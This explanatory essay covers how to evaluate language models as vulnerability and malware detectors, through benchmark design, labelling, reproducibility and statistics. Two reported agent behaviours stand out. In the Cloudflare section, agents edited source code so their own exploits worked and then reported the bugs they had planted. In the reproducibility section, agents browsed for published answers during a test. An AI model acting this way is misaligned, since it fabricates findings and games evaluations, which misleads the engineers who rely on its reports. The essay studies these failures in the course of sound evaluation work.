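Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a harness the company built to search its own code for vulnerabilities. Some agents map a repository, and others each look for one type of flaw in a limited area. They can compile and attack small pieces of the code. A separate agent, which isn't allowed to report flaws of its own, tries to disprove each finding. A different model later checks the findings again.

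Repeated runs and second opinions affect errors in opposite ways. Take a model with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, and suppose that a second reading makes errors independently of the first:

| Rule | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| Flag if either reading does | 99% | 19% | 5% |
| Flag only if both do | 81% | 1% | 45% |

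Both rules improve discrimination, raising $d'$ from about 2.6 to 3.2, but only because the two readings' errors are independent. A second reading that always repeats the first one's mistakes adds nothing. This is a good reason to use a different model for the second reading, as Cloudflare does, although two models can also make the same mistakes.

With the early version of its system, Cloudflare found that a single run caught only about half of the bugs that several runs caught together, and that single runs mostly found the simpler bugs. Repeated runs help less when some bugs are much harder to find than others. If every bug had a 50% chance of turning up in each run, five runs would find about 97% of them. If half of the bugs had a 90% chance and the other half had a 10% chance, a single run would still find half of them on average, but five runs would find only about 70%.

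A model may be unable to find some bugs because it doesn't understand the kind of flaw involved. For those, $q$ is zero, and $1 - (1 - q)^k$ stays at zero however many runs there are. More runs can help only when the model missed a bug through bad luck or limited attention. They also can't show how many bugs remain, because new findings stop whether the model has found every bug or only the ones it can recognize. Cloudflare doesn't claim a miss rate, since nobody has a complete list of the bugs in its code.

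Cloudflare's safeguards against false positives are more impressive. The company wrote in *Project Glasswing*, "Ask a model to find bugs, and it will find them". Some of its agents edited the source code to make their own exploits work, then reported the bugs they had created. Cloudflare now requires a test that works on the original code and treats any finding without one as fake. This rule will also discard some real bugs that are hard to reproduce.

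Of 20,799 candidates, about 12,057 passed validation. Findings from another harness brought the total to 13,841. Removing 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 misdirected or low-risk findings left 7,245 for engineers to fix. The rejection rate at validation fell from 40% to 11% after Cloudflare gave the searching agents better information about each repository, so many of the earlier rejections seem to have come from missing context.

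Unlike a guard that gives a single verdict, Cloudflare's harness responds to an empty result by marking the searching agent's work as "shallow" and running the task again. Sometimes an agent finds nothing because a component has crashed, and without a check the harness could record the failed run as successful.

### Does a more thorough agent raise more false alarms?

*Introducing dfbench v1* (2026) measures coverage, precision and cost on larger projects than most of the other tests. It comes from depthfirst, a security company whose own model is among those tested. The benchmark has 253 tasks with 910 known vulnerabilities. The median repository has 2,169 files, and 57% of the vulnerabilities require an agent to connect at least three parts of a system. The agents have no network access, and the company removed clues to the fixes.

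Agents that found more of the known vulnerabilities generally had lower precision. GPT-5.6 Sol kept writing down possible flaws and returning to uncertain code, so it reported more real vulnerabilities and more false alarms. Gemini 3.6 Flash tended to stop after one or two ideas, and its precision was higher. In one false alarm, an agent correctly worked out that a web framework keeps one shared cache per process, and found a test that ran two applications in the same process. It then reported that one application could receive the other's pages, without verifying that this could happen.

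More reasoning sometimes made the results worse. When depthfirst asked agents to update an old list of vulnerabilities after the code had changed, those in higher thinking modes were worse at recognizing that a flaw had been fixed. They kept finding reasons to believe that something was still wrong. The DeepSeek model Liu and Gao tested also raised more false alarms with reasoning on. However, GPT-5.2 Codex's result in BinaryAudit shows that longer reasoning doesn't always have this effect.

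The precision figures rest on only 27 tasks and a debatable assumption. To decide whether an unexpected finding is false, depthfirst uses files in popular projects where someone fixed a vulnerability and nobody reported another for at least nine months. It assumes that few vulnerabilities remain in such files. The company estimates the remaining risk as

$$P(\text{another flaw} \mid \text{none reported by day } t) = 1 - \frac{1 - \pi}{P(\text{none reported by day } t)}$$

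Here $\pi$ is the share of files that had another flaw to begin with. Nobody knows this share, so depthfirst assumes 10%, and the risk for the most popular projects then falls below 2% after about 500 days. The company writes that $\pi$ doesn't matter because the risk falls over time in any case. The risk does fall, but how far depends on $\pi$. With the same data and a $\pi$ of 20%, the remaining risk would be about 13%. The old bugs in Firefox are also a reason to be careful about treating years without a reported bug as evidence of safety.

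However, depthfirst's researchers reviewed the unexpected findings from early runs by hand. Correcting the labels changed precision by less than five percentage points, so the assumption probably doesn't distort the results much.

### When there is time to investigate

Opus 4.6 took an average of 45 minutes and cost about $4.30 per attempt in BinaryAudit. At that price, checking the roughly 20,000 releases that PyPI received each week in 2022 would cost about $86,000 a week. Cloudflare's longest scan of a single repository took just over 14 hours. The company runs its large scans periodically and uses smaller, cheaper checks for individual code changes.

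The multinational company in Montaruli and colleagues' study had about 43 new releases a day to check, and checking them would cost around $185 a day. But if Opus 4.6 raised false alarms as often as it did on Quesma's clean programs, the company would get about ten false alarms a day, compared with little more than one from the study's much simpler detector at its loosest setting. The model might do considerably better on Python packages than on machine code, because the packages usually include readable source code.

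## How can a detection test be made reproducible?

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same four WordPress plugins three times, with the same five prompts each time. Claude Opus 4.6 found the known flaw in 55% of its attempts in the first round, 70% in the second and 65% in the third. Gemini 3.1 Pro found it in 50%, 50% and 45%, so after only one round, Opus 4.6 would have looked only slightly better.

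Repeating a run shows how much a score varies when the setup stays the same, but not whether the finding holds for other models or artifacts. Gemini gave the same result in all three rounds for 95% of its combinations of prompt and plugin, but many of those results were misses. One plugin had a flaw that none of the six models ever found.

Repeating the test with new models shows whether a finding is specific to the original ones. Liu and Gao found that false assurances mislead models more than false alarms do, then repeated the test with seven new models and saw the same effect in six. The exception, kimi-k2.6, was so inclined to answer "vulnerable" that neither false assurances nor false alarms changed its verdicts. It also gave no verdict in 24 of 369 answers.

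The hardest check is to collect new artifacts and test whether the conclusion still holds. A developer who relies on a guard needs this check most, because attackers won't reuse the test set.

### Where should the labels come from?

A tester should settle the labels first, because they define what counts as a miss.

A scanner's verdict is the easiest label to get. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious SkillBench*, gathered 182,699 records from 13 public collections of data about agent skills, and 93% of the labels came from automated scanners. They did not treat a scanner's verdict alone as proof that a skill is malicious. If they had relied on one, they would also have needed a rule for in-between verdicts such as brin's "caution".

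Human review corrects many mistakes. In the npm study, experts rejected almost 18% of the supposedly malicious versions. But review is slow, and a reviewer who has already seen the scanner's verdict may simply agree with it. Two people should label each artifact separately, and the tester should report how often they disagreed.

Running the artifact gives strong evidence of an attack if one occurs, but only weak evidence of safety if none does. It also changes which attacks end up in the test. Guo and colleagues report that 94.5% of the generated code-based attacks in MalSkillBench passed the runtime check, compared with 75.8% of the instruction-based ones. Some of the rejected instructions might have worked on a different agent.

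In a constructed pair, the tester writes a vulnerable version and a fixed one, so the labels are known from the start. Pairs are the best way to find out whether a model notices the detail that matters, but constructing them can leave traces. Wang and colleagues found lines marking where the "original skill" began or ended in 888 of their skills. After they removed seven kinds of traces, a simple classifier did almost as well as before, so it hadn't mainly relied on those traces. A classifier might rely on them more in another set of pairs.

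It is usually worth the effort to support a "malicious" label with evidence from running the artifact or knowledge of how it was built. There is no good substitute for human review when labeling an artifact safe. The tester should also record how each label was assigned, so that others can recalculate the results without the weakest labels.

### What a wrong reference does to recall

Suppose a test has 1,000 artifacts, of which 200 are real threats. The reference scanner flags 160 of the threats and 40 of the safe artifacts. The model flags 120 threats and 40 safe artifacts, so its true recall is 60% and its true false positive rate is 5%. But the tester doesn't know which artifacts are really threats, and treats the 200 the scanner flagged as the threats.

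If the model's errors have nothing to do with the scanner's, the model flags 60% of the scanner's 160 real threats, which is 96, and 5% of its 40 false alarms, which is 2. Measured recall is 98 out of 200, or 49%. In general, if $s$ is the scanner's precision,

$$\text{measured recall} = s\,r + (1-s)\,f$$

Suppose the model and the scanner make similar mistakes. All 120 threats the model catches are among the 160 that the scanner catches, and 20 of the model's false alarms are also the scanner's. Measured recall is then 140 out of 200, or 70%.

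| | True value | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 49% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Precision | 75% | 61% | 88% |

The model flags the same number of threats and safe artifacts in both cases, but it looks better when its judgments resemble the scanner's. This is a particular risk if the scanner also uses a language model.

To correct for this, people can check a random sample from each of four groups: artifacts that the scanner and the model both flagged, that only the scanner flagged, that only the model flagged, and that neither flagged. Reviewing the last group is tedious but necessary, because it's the only way to find threats that both missed.

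Snyk, which sells code-scanning software, had this problem with its own reference. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) compared five configurations of Claude with 44 findings that Snyk's analyser had made in ten small JavaScript projects. They acknowledge that treating those findings as the truth would be circular. In one project, all 25 model runs reported an SQL injection that doesn't exist, because the function only prints the query and returns an empty list. In another, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that is probably real but that Snyk's analyser had missed. The scoring program counted both as reports outside the reference. Because the runs agreed in both cases, repeating them couldn't distinguish the probable flaw from the false alarm, and somebody had to read the code.

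### Keeping the artifacts the same

Malicious pages go offline and package repositories delete malware, so a list of names and addresses isn't enough to repeat a test. According to Superagent, each record in brin's public dataset has an identifier, a scan date and sometimes a version, but the listed fields don't include the scanned content. A tester should save exactly what the model received and any outside evidence, such as a domain's age on the day of the test, and publish a digital fingerprint of every file.

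Wang and colleagues found data missing from several sources when they searched for skills. One paper described more than 3,000 skills with backdoors, but its public repository contained only three examples. Another dataset listed 157 confirmed malicious skills without including the skills themselves, so Wang and colleagues had to recover them from the original researchers' old copies. A third was described as having 350 records but had 347. The team recorded these gaps and pinned every source they used to an exact revision.

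Saved malware is still dangerous, so Wang and colleagues handled it only as text and never ran a script or opened a link. That precaution is enough for a single-pass test, although Superagent also ran its model inside an isolated virtual machine. If the model has tools, the tester has to restrict what it can reach, both for safety and to keep the test valid. In Neef and colleagues' preliminary tests, some agents went online and found the published reports of the flaws they were supposed to discover. The researchers then told the agents not to browse, but cutting off the network would have been more reliable and would also have limited the damage if an agent attacked something outside the test.

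Duplicates make a test look bigger than it is. Wang and colleagues started with 8,414 malicious skills and removed copies that were identical or differed only in formatting, leaving 7,539. Many of these shared a template, so the researchers grouped the skills by similarity into 4,588 families. The largest family has 146 members, so a model that learns to recognise one of them could get credit for 146 detections.

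The comparison also found 34 texts that some sources labeled malicious and others labeled benign. Wang and colleagues excluded all 34 from the main test instead of choosing one label for each. Some of these conflicts may not be mistakes, because an attacker can add a malicious script to a harmless skill without changing its instructions. The two versions would then have the same instruction text but deserve different labels.

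Safe artifacts need as much care as malicious ones. The absence of a flag is weak evidence that an artifact is safe, and Wang and colleagues accepted only 2,251 of 48,217 benign candidates for their main pool. A test should have a random sample of ordinary safe artifacts, to estimate how many false alarms users would get, and a separate set of difficult ones like those in AWS's benchmark, to find out what confuses the model. A single false positive rate for both sets would depend on how many difficult samples the tester included.

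### A good score that didn't carry over to new sources

After these exclusions, MaliciousSkillBench has 9,740 skills, 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign. Eleven of the 13 sources supplied malicious skills. Wang and colleagues used the benchmark to measure how much a detector's score depends on having seen skills from the same source.

Their best detector isn't a language model. It counts words and pairs of words in a skill's main instruction file, gives more weight to rare ones, and learns from labeled examples which of them point to malicious skills. The researchers scored it with macro-F1, which is the plain average of two $F_1$ scores, one for finding malicious skills and one for finding benign ones:

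$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{F_{1,\text{malicious}} + F_{1,\text{benign}}}{2}$$

Averaging $F_1$ over the two classes matters because most of the skills are malicious. A program that labels every skill malicious gets an $F_1$ of 0.87 on the malicious class in the random test. Its $F_1$ on the benign class is zero, so its macro-F1 is only 0.435.

They divided the skills into training and test sets in several ways:

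| How they chose the test skills | Macro-F1 | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.932 | 96.5% | 9.4% |
| With no malicious family in both training and test sets | 0.916 | 94.6% | 8.7% |
| From three sources left out of training | 0.665 | 95.6% | 62.4% |

On the unseen sources, the detector still caught 802 of 839 malicious skills, but it also flagged 340 of 545 benign ones. Testing only recall would have missed this failure. $d'$ fell from about 3.1 in the random test to 1.4, so the threshold doesn't explain the failure. The detector had apparently learned to recognize skills from its training sources and treated many unfamiliar ones as malicious.

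Wang and colleagues ran the detector with three random seeds and got identical predictions each time, so the 0.932 result was reproducible in the narrowest sense.

The drop to 0.665 isn't a general estimate for new sources, because one held-out source had 728 malicious skills and no benign ones, while another was almost entirely benign and produced 293 of the 340 false alarms. The sources also differ in how people wrote and labeled the skills. With equal numbers of malicious and benign skills in training and testing, the false positive rate on the unseen sources fell to 43.3% and macro-F1 rose to 0.710. Holding out one source at a time gave macro-F1 scores from 0.329 to 0.733.

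Three existing scanners did no better on the same unseen sources. Cisco's scanner caught only 2.5% of the malicious skills and flagged 1.1% of the benign ones. SkillSpector caught none of the malicious skills. SkillFortify caught 25.3% of them but flagged 49.9% of the benign skills, about twice the rate. But the scanners received only the main instruction file, without scripts, and SkillSpector ran with its language model switched off.

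A frontier model with a security prompt wasn't trained on these splits, so it might hold up much better. It could still have the same problem if a developer adjusts the prompt until it works on skills from one marketplace. The final test should therefore use sources the developer didn't draw on when writing the prompt.

### Recording the run

Evertz, Risse and colleagues reviewed 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security for *Chasing Shadows* (2025). They looked for nine common pitfalls and found at least one in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained. Several of these come down to missing details about the run, such as a model name that could refer to several versions. At a minimum, a tester should publish the following:

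| What to publish | Details |
|---|---|
| Model | Dated version, provider and date of the calls |
| Prompt | Full system prompt, user message and answer format |
| Reasoning | Effort setting, token limit, and temperature if adjustable |
| Long files | What the software cuts, and which artifacts this affects |
| Missing verdicts | Refusals, malformed answers and timeouts, counted separately |
| Repeats | Runs per artifact and the rule for combining them |

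Even with all of these fixed, identical requests can get different answers. Part of the variation is deliberate. A model gives each possible next token $i$ a score $\ell_i$, and the software picks a token at random with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose the only options are "dangerous" and "safe", and "dangerous" scores 0.4 higher. At a temperature of 1, the model answers "dangerous" about 60% of the time. At 0.1 it does so 98% of the time, and at 0 the software always picks the higher score.

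But the scores also fluctuate. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains that providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can affect the calculation. Successive requests may also run on different hardware. *M-GATE* (2026) points out that temperature 0 therefore reduces the variation but doesn't remove it, and that some reasoning models don't accept temperature 0.

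According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), these fluctuations have little effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but a large effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. In a detection test, the artifacts whose verdicts change will therefore mostly be the borderline ones. Identifying them through repeated runs is useful in itself, because an attacker has a fair chance of getting a package past a guard that catches it only half the time.

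A high rate of agreement between scans can hide inconsistency in the findings they report. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten identical scans of Pillow, a Python image library. Of 8,115 candidate flaws, 93.1% got the same verdict every time. But each scan reported only 125 to 147 findings, and 509 candidates switched between "buggy" and "false positive". The agreement rate was high mainly because most candidates were never reported. Of the findings that rested on a single judgment, only 15.8% were unanimous across the ten scans.

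Tal and colleagues found a similar contrast in Snyk's test. When Claude found a flaw in the reference set, it found it in all five runs 85% of the time. Of its 161 reports outside the reference set, 80 appeared in only one run. How often this happened depended on the model. At medium effort, Claude Opus 4.6 made five such reports, all of which appeared in more than one run, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 60, of which 37 appeared in only one. Consistent results could still be incomplete, as on the largest project, where Opus 4.6 at high effort gave identical results every time but missed every path traversal flaw (one that lets a visitor reach files outside the intended folder) in the reference set.

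The run should also include a neutral prompt that asks for the same verdict without the security instructions. Replacing the instructions with a harmless paragraph of equal length would check whether the extra text alone had an effect.

Official guidance covers part of this work. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, invited comments on draft guidance until 31 March 2026 and describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In July, an international network of government AI institutes published its own best practices (NAAIMES, 2026). These explicitly exclude how to build an evaluation and interpret its results, so they don't help a security tester with labels or the choice of artifacts.

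### How much can a small test show?

brin-bench's overall recall was 79 out of 185, but a different sample of 185 threats would have given a different figure. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The Wilson interval works well for small samples and for rates near zero. If a model flags a share $\hat p$ of $n$ artifacts, the limits are

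$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{k^2}{2n} \pm k\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{k^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{k^2}{n}}$$

with $k = 1.96$ for 95%. For overall recall, $\hat p$ is 0.427 and $n$ is 185. The centre of the interval is then 0.429 and the distance to each limit is 0.071, so it runs from 36% to 50%.

| Result in brin-bench | Count | Measured rate | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, all categories | 79 of 185 | 43% | 36% to 50% |
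| Recall, skills | 39 of 50 | 78% | 65% to 87% |
| Recall, packages | 2 of 7 | 29% | 8% to 64% |
| False positive rate | 4 of 300 | 1.3% | 0.5% to 3.4% |

For packages, the simpler formula in many textbooks would give a recall range of −5% to 62%, but recall can't be negative. The Wilson interval never goes below 0%.

Even small differences within the interval for the false positive rate matter a great deal in use. If 1% of artifacts were threats and recall was 43%, about 45% of alarms would be real at a false positive rate of 0.5%, but only about 11% at 3.4%.

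Showing that a false positive rate is very low takes many safe artifacts. If a model raises no false alarms on $n$ safe artifacts, the upper Wilson limit on its false positive rate is $k^2/(n + k^2)$, where $k = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Getting this limit below 0.1% takes about 3,840 safe artifacts. Getting it below 0.01%, the rate that PyPI's interviewees still considered too high, takes about 38,400.

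Repeating a test on the same artifacts doesn't make up for having too few of them. Neef and colleagues' 63% for Opus 4.6 comes from 60 attempts on only four plugins, so treating the attempts as independent cases would make the confidence interval far too narrow. If the model decided 40 of brin-bench's 185 threats by coin toss and always gave the same verdict on the rest, its recall would typically vary by only about 1.7 points between runs. The uncertainty from having just 185 threats is much larger, at seven points on either side.

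NIST recommends a statistical model that can separate these sources of variation by estimating each item's difficulty. It demonstrated the method on 22 language models and three general benchmarks. But no statistical method can correct for wrong labels or for a sample that doesn't resemble real use.

### Comparing two prompts on the same artifacts

Suppose Superagent reran its test with a neutral prompt and the model caught 65 of the 185 threats instead of 79. The intervals would be 29% to 42% for the neutral prompt and 36% to 50% for the security prompt. Because the intervals overlap, a tester might conclude that the difference could easily be due to chance.

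That conclusion ignores the fact that both prompts judged the same artifacts. The threats that both caught or both missed don't favor either prompt, so only the disagreements count. If the prompts were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. Let $b$ be the number of threats that only the security prompt caught and $c$ the number that only the neutral prompt caught. If $b$ is larger than $c$, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

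$$p = 2\sum_{i=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

This is the exact version of McNemar's test. The same totals, 79 and 65, can give very different results:

| | Both caught | Only security prompt | Only neutral prompt | Neither caught | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few disagreements | 60 | 19 | 5 | 101 | 0.007 |
| Many disagreements | 35 | 44 | 30 | 76 | 0.13 |

In the first row, when only one prompt catches a threat, it is almost always the security prompt, which is good evidence that the security prompt raises recall. In the second row, the two prompts catch largely different threats, so the security prompt's advantage could be luck. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the totals alone, so testers should publish the verdict on every artifact.

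The tester then has to do the same for the safe artifacts, but brin-bench is too small for this. If the neutral prompt produced only one of the security prompt's four false alarms and no others, there would be three disagreements, all in one direction, and $p$ would be 0.25. Even when all the disagreements are in one direction, at least six are needed for $p$ to fall below the usual 0.05.

If the tester runs each prompt several times, they should combine the runs into one verdict per artifact, for example by majority vote, before counting disagreements. Counting five runs on one artifact as five artifacts would make chance differences look convincing. The tester should choose the rule for combining runs before seeing the results.

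### Should the labels be public?

Anyone can check the answers if the labels are public. Wang and colleagues found the 34 conflicts only because they could compare labels from different sources. Public labels also let others recalculate results by attack type, or check whether one family of near-copies accounts for most of the misses.

If the test data is published, future models may train on the answers. Evertz and colleagues measured the effect of leaked data by including 20% of the test data when they trained a model further, which raised its $F_1$ by about 0.08 to 0.11. That increase is more than enough to change a ranking, and most AI companies don't disclose their training data in enough detail for an outsider to rule out a leak.

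AWS publishes the samples of its Deception Benchmark but keeps the labels private, and scores the verdicts that others submit. This makes memorising the answers much harder, but a company could still label the public samples itself. A participant could also work out labels by submitting repeatedly. If they change one verdict and the exact score rises, the new verdict was right. One verdict in 9,695 changes accuracy by only about 0.01 percentage points, so rounding the scores and limiting submissions would help.

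Because the samples are secret, everyone has to trust AWS to label them correctly. If a sample labeled safe is actually exploitable, a model that flags it loses a point, and the model's developer can't see which sample was responsible. AWS reported its own label checks, and it also sells security products.

For most tests, it is better to publish a random portion of the labels immediately and withhold the rest for a limited time. Outsiders could use the public portion to estimate how many labels are wrong. The tester could also publish a digital fingerprint of the withheld labels at the start, which would reveal any later change to them. The tester could then release those labels when a new set of artifacts replaces the old one.

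Scoring by an organization with no product to sell would also help. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government program that tests models on data they haven't seen. The program will initially focus on models that interpret images, so it won't cover malicious packages or vulnerable code at first.
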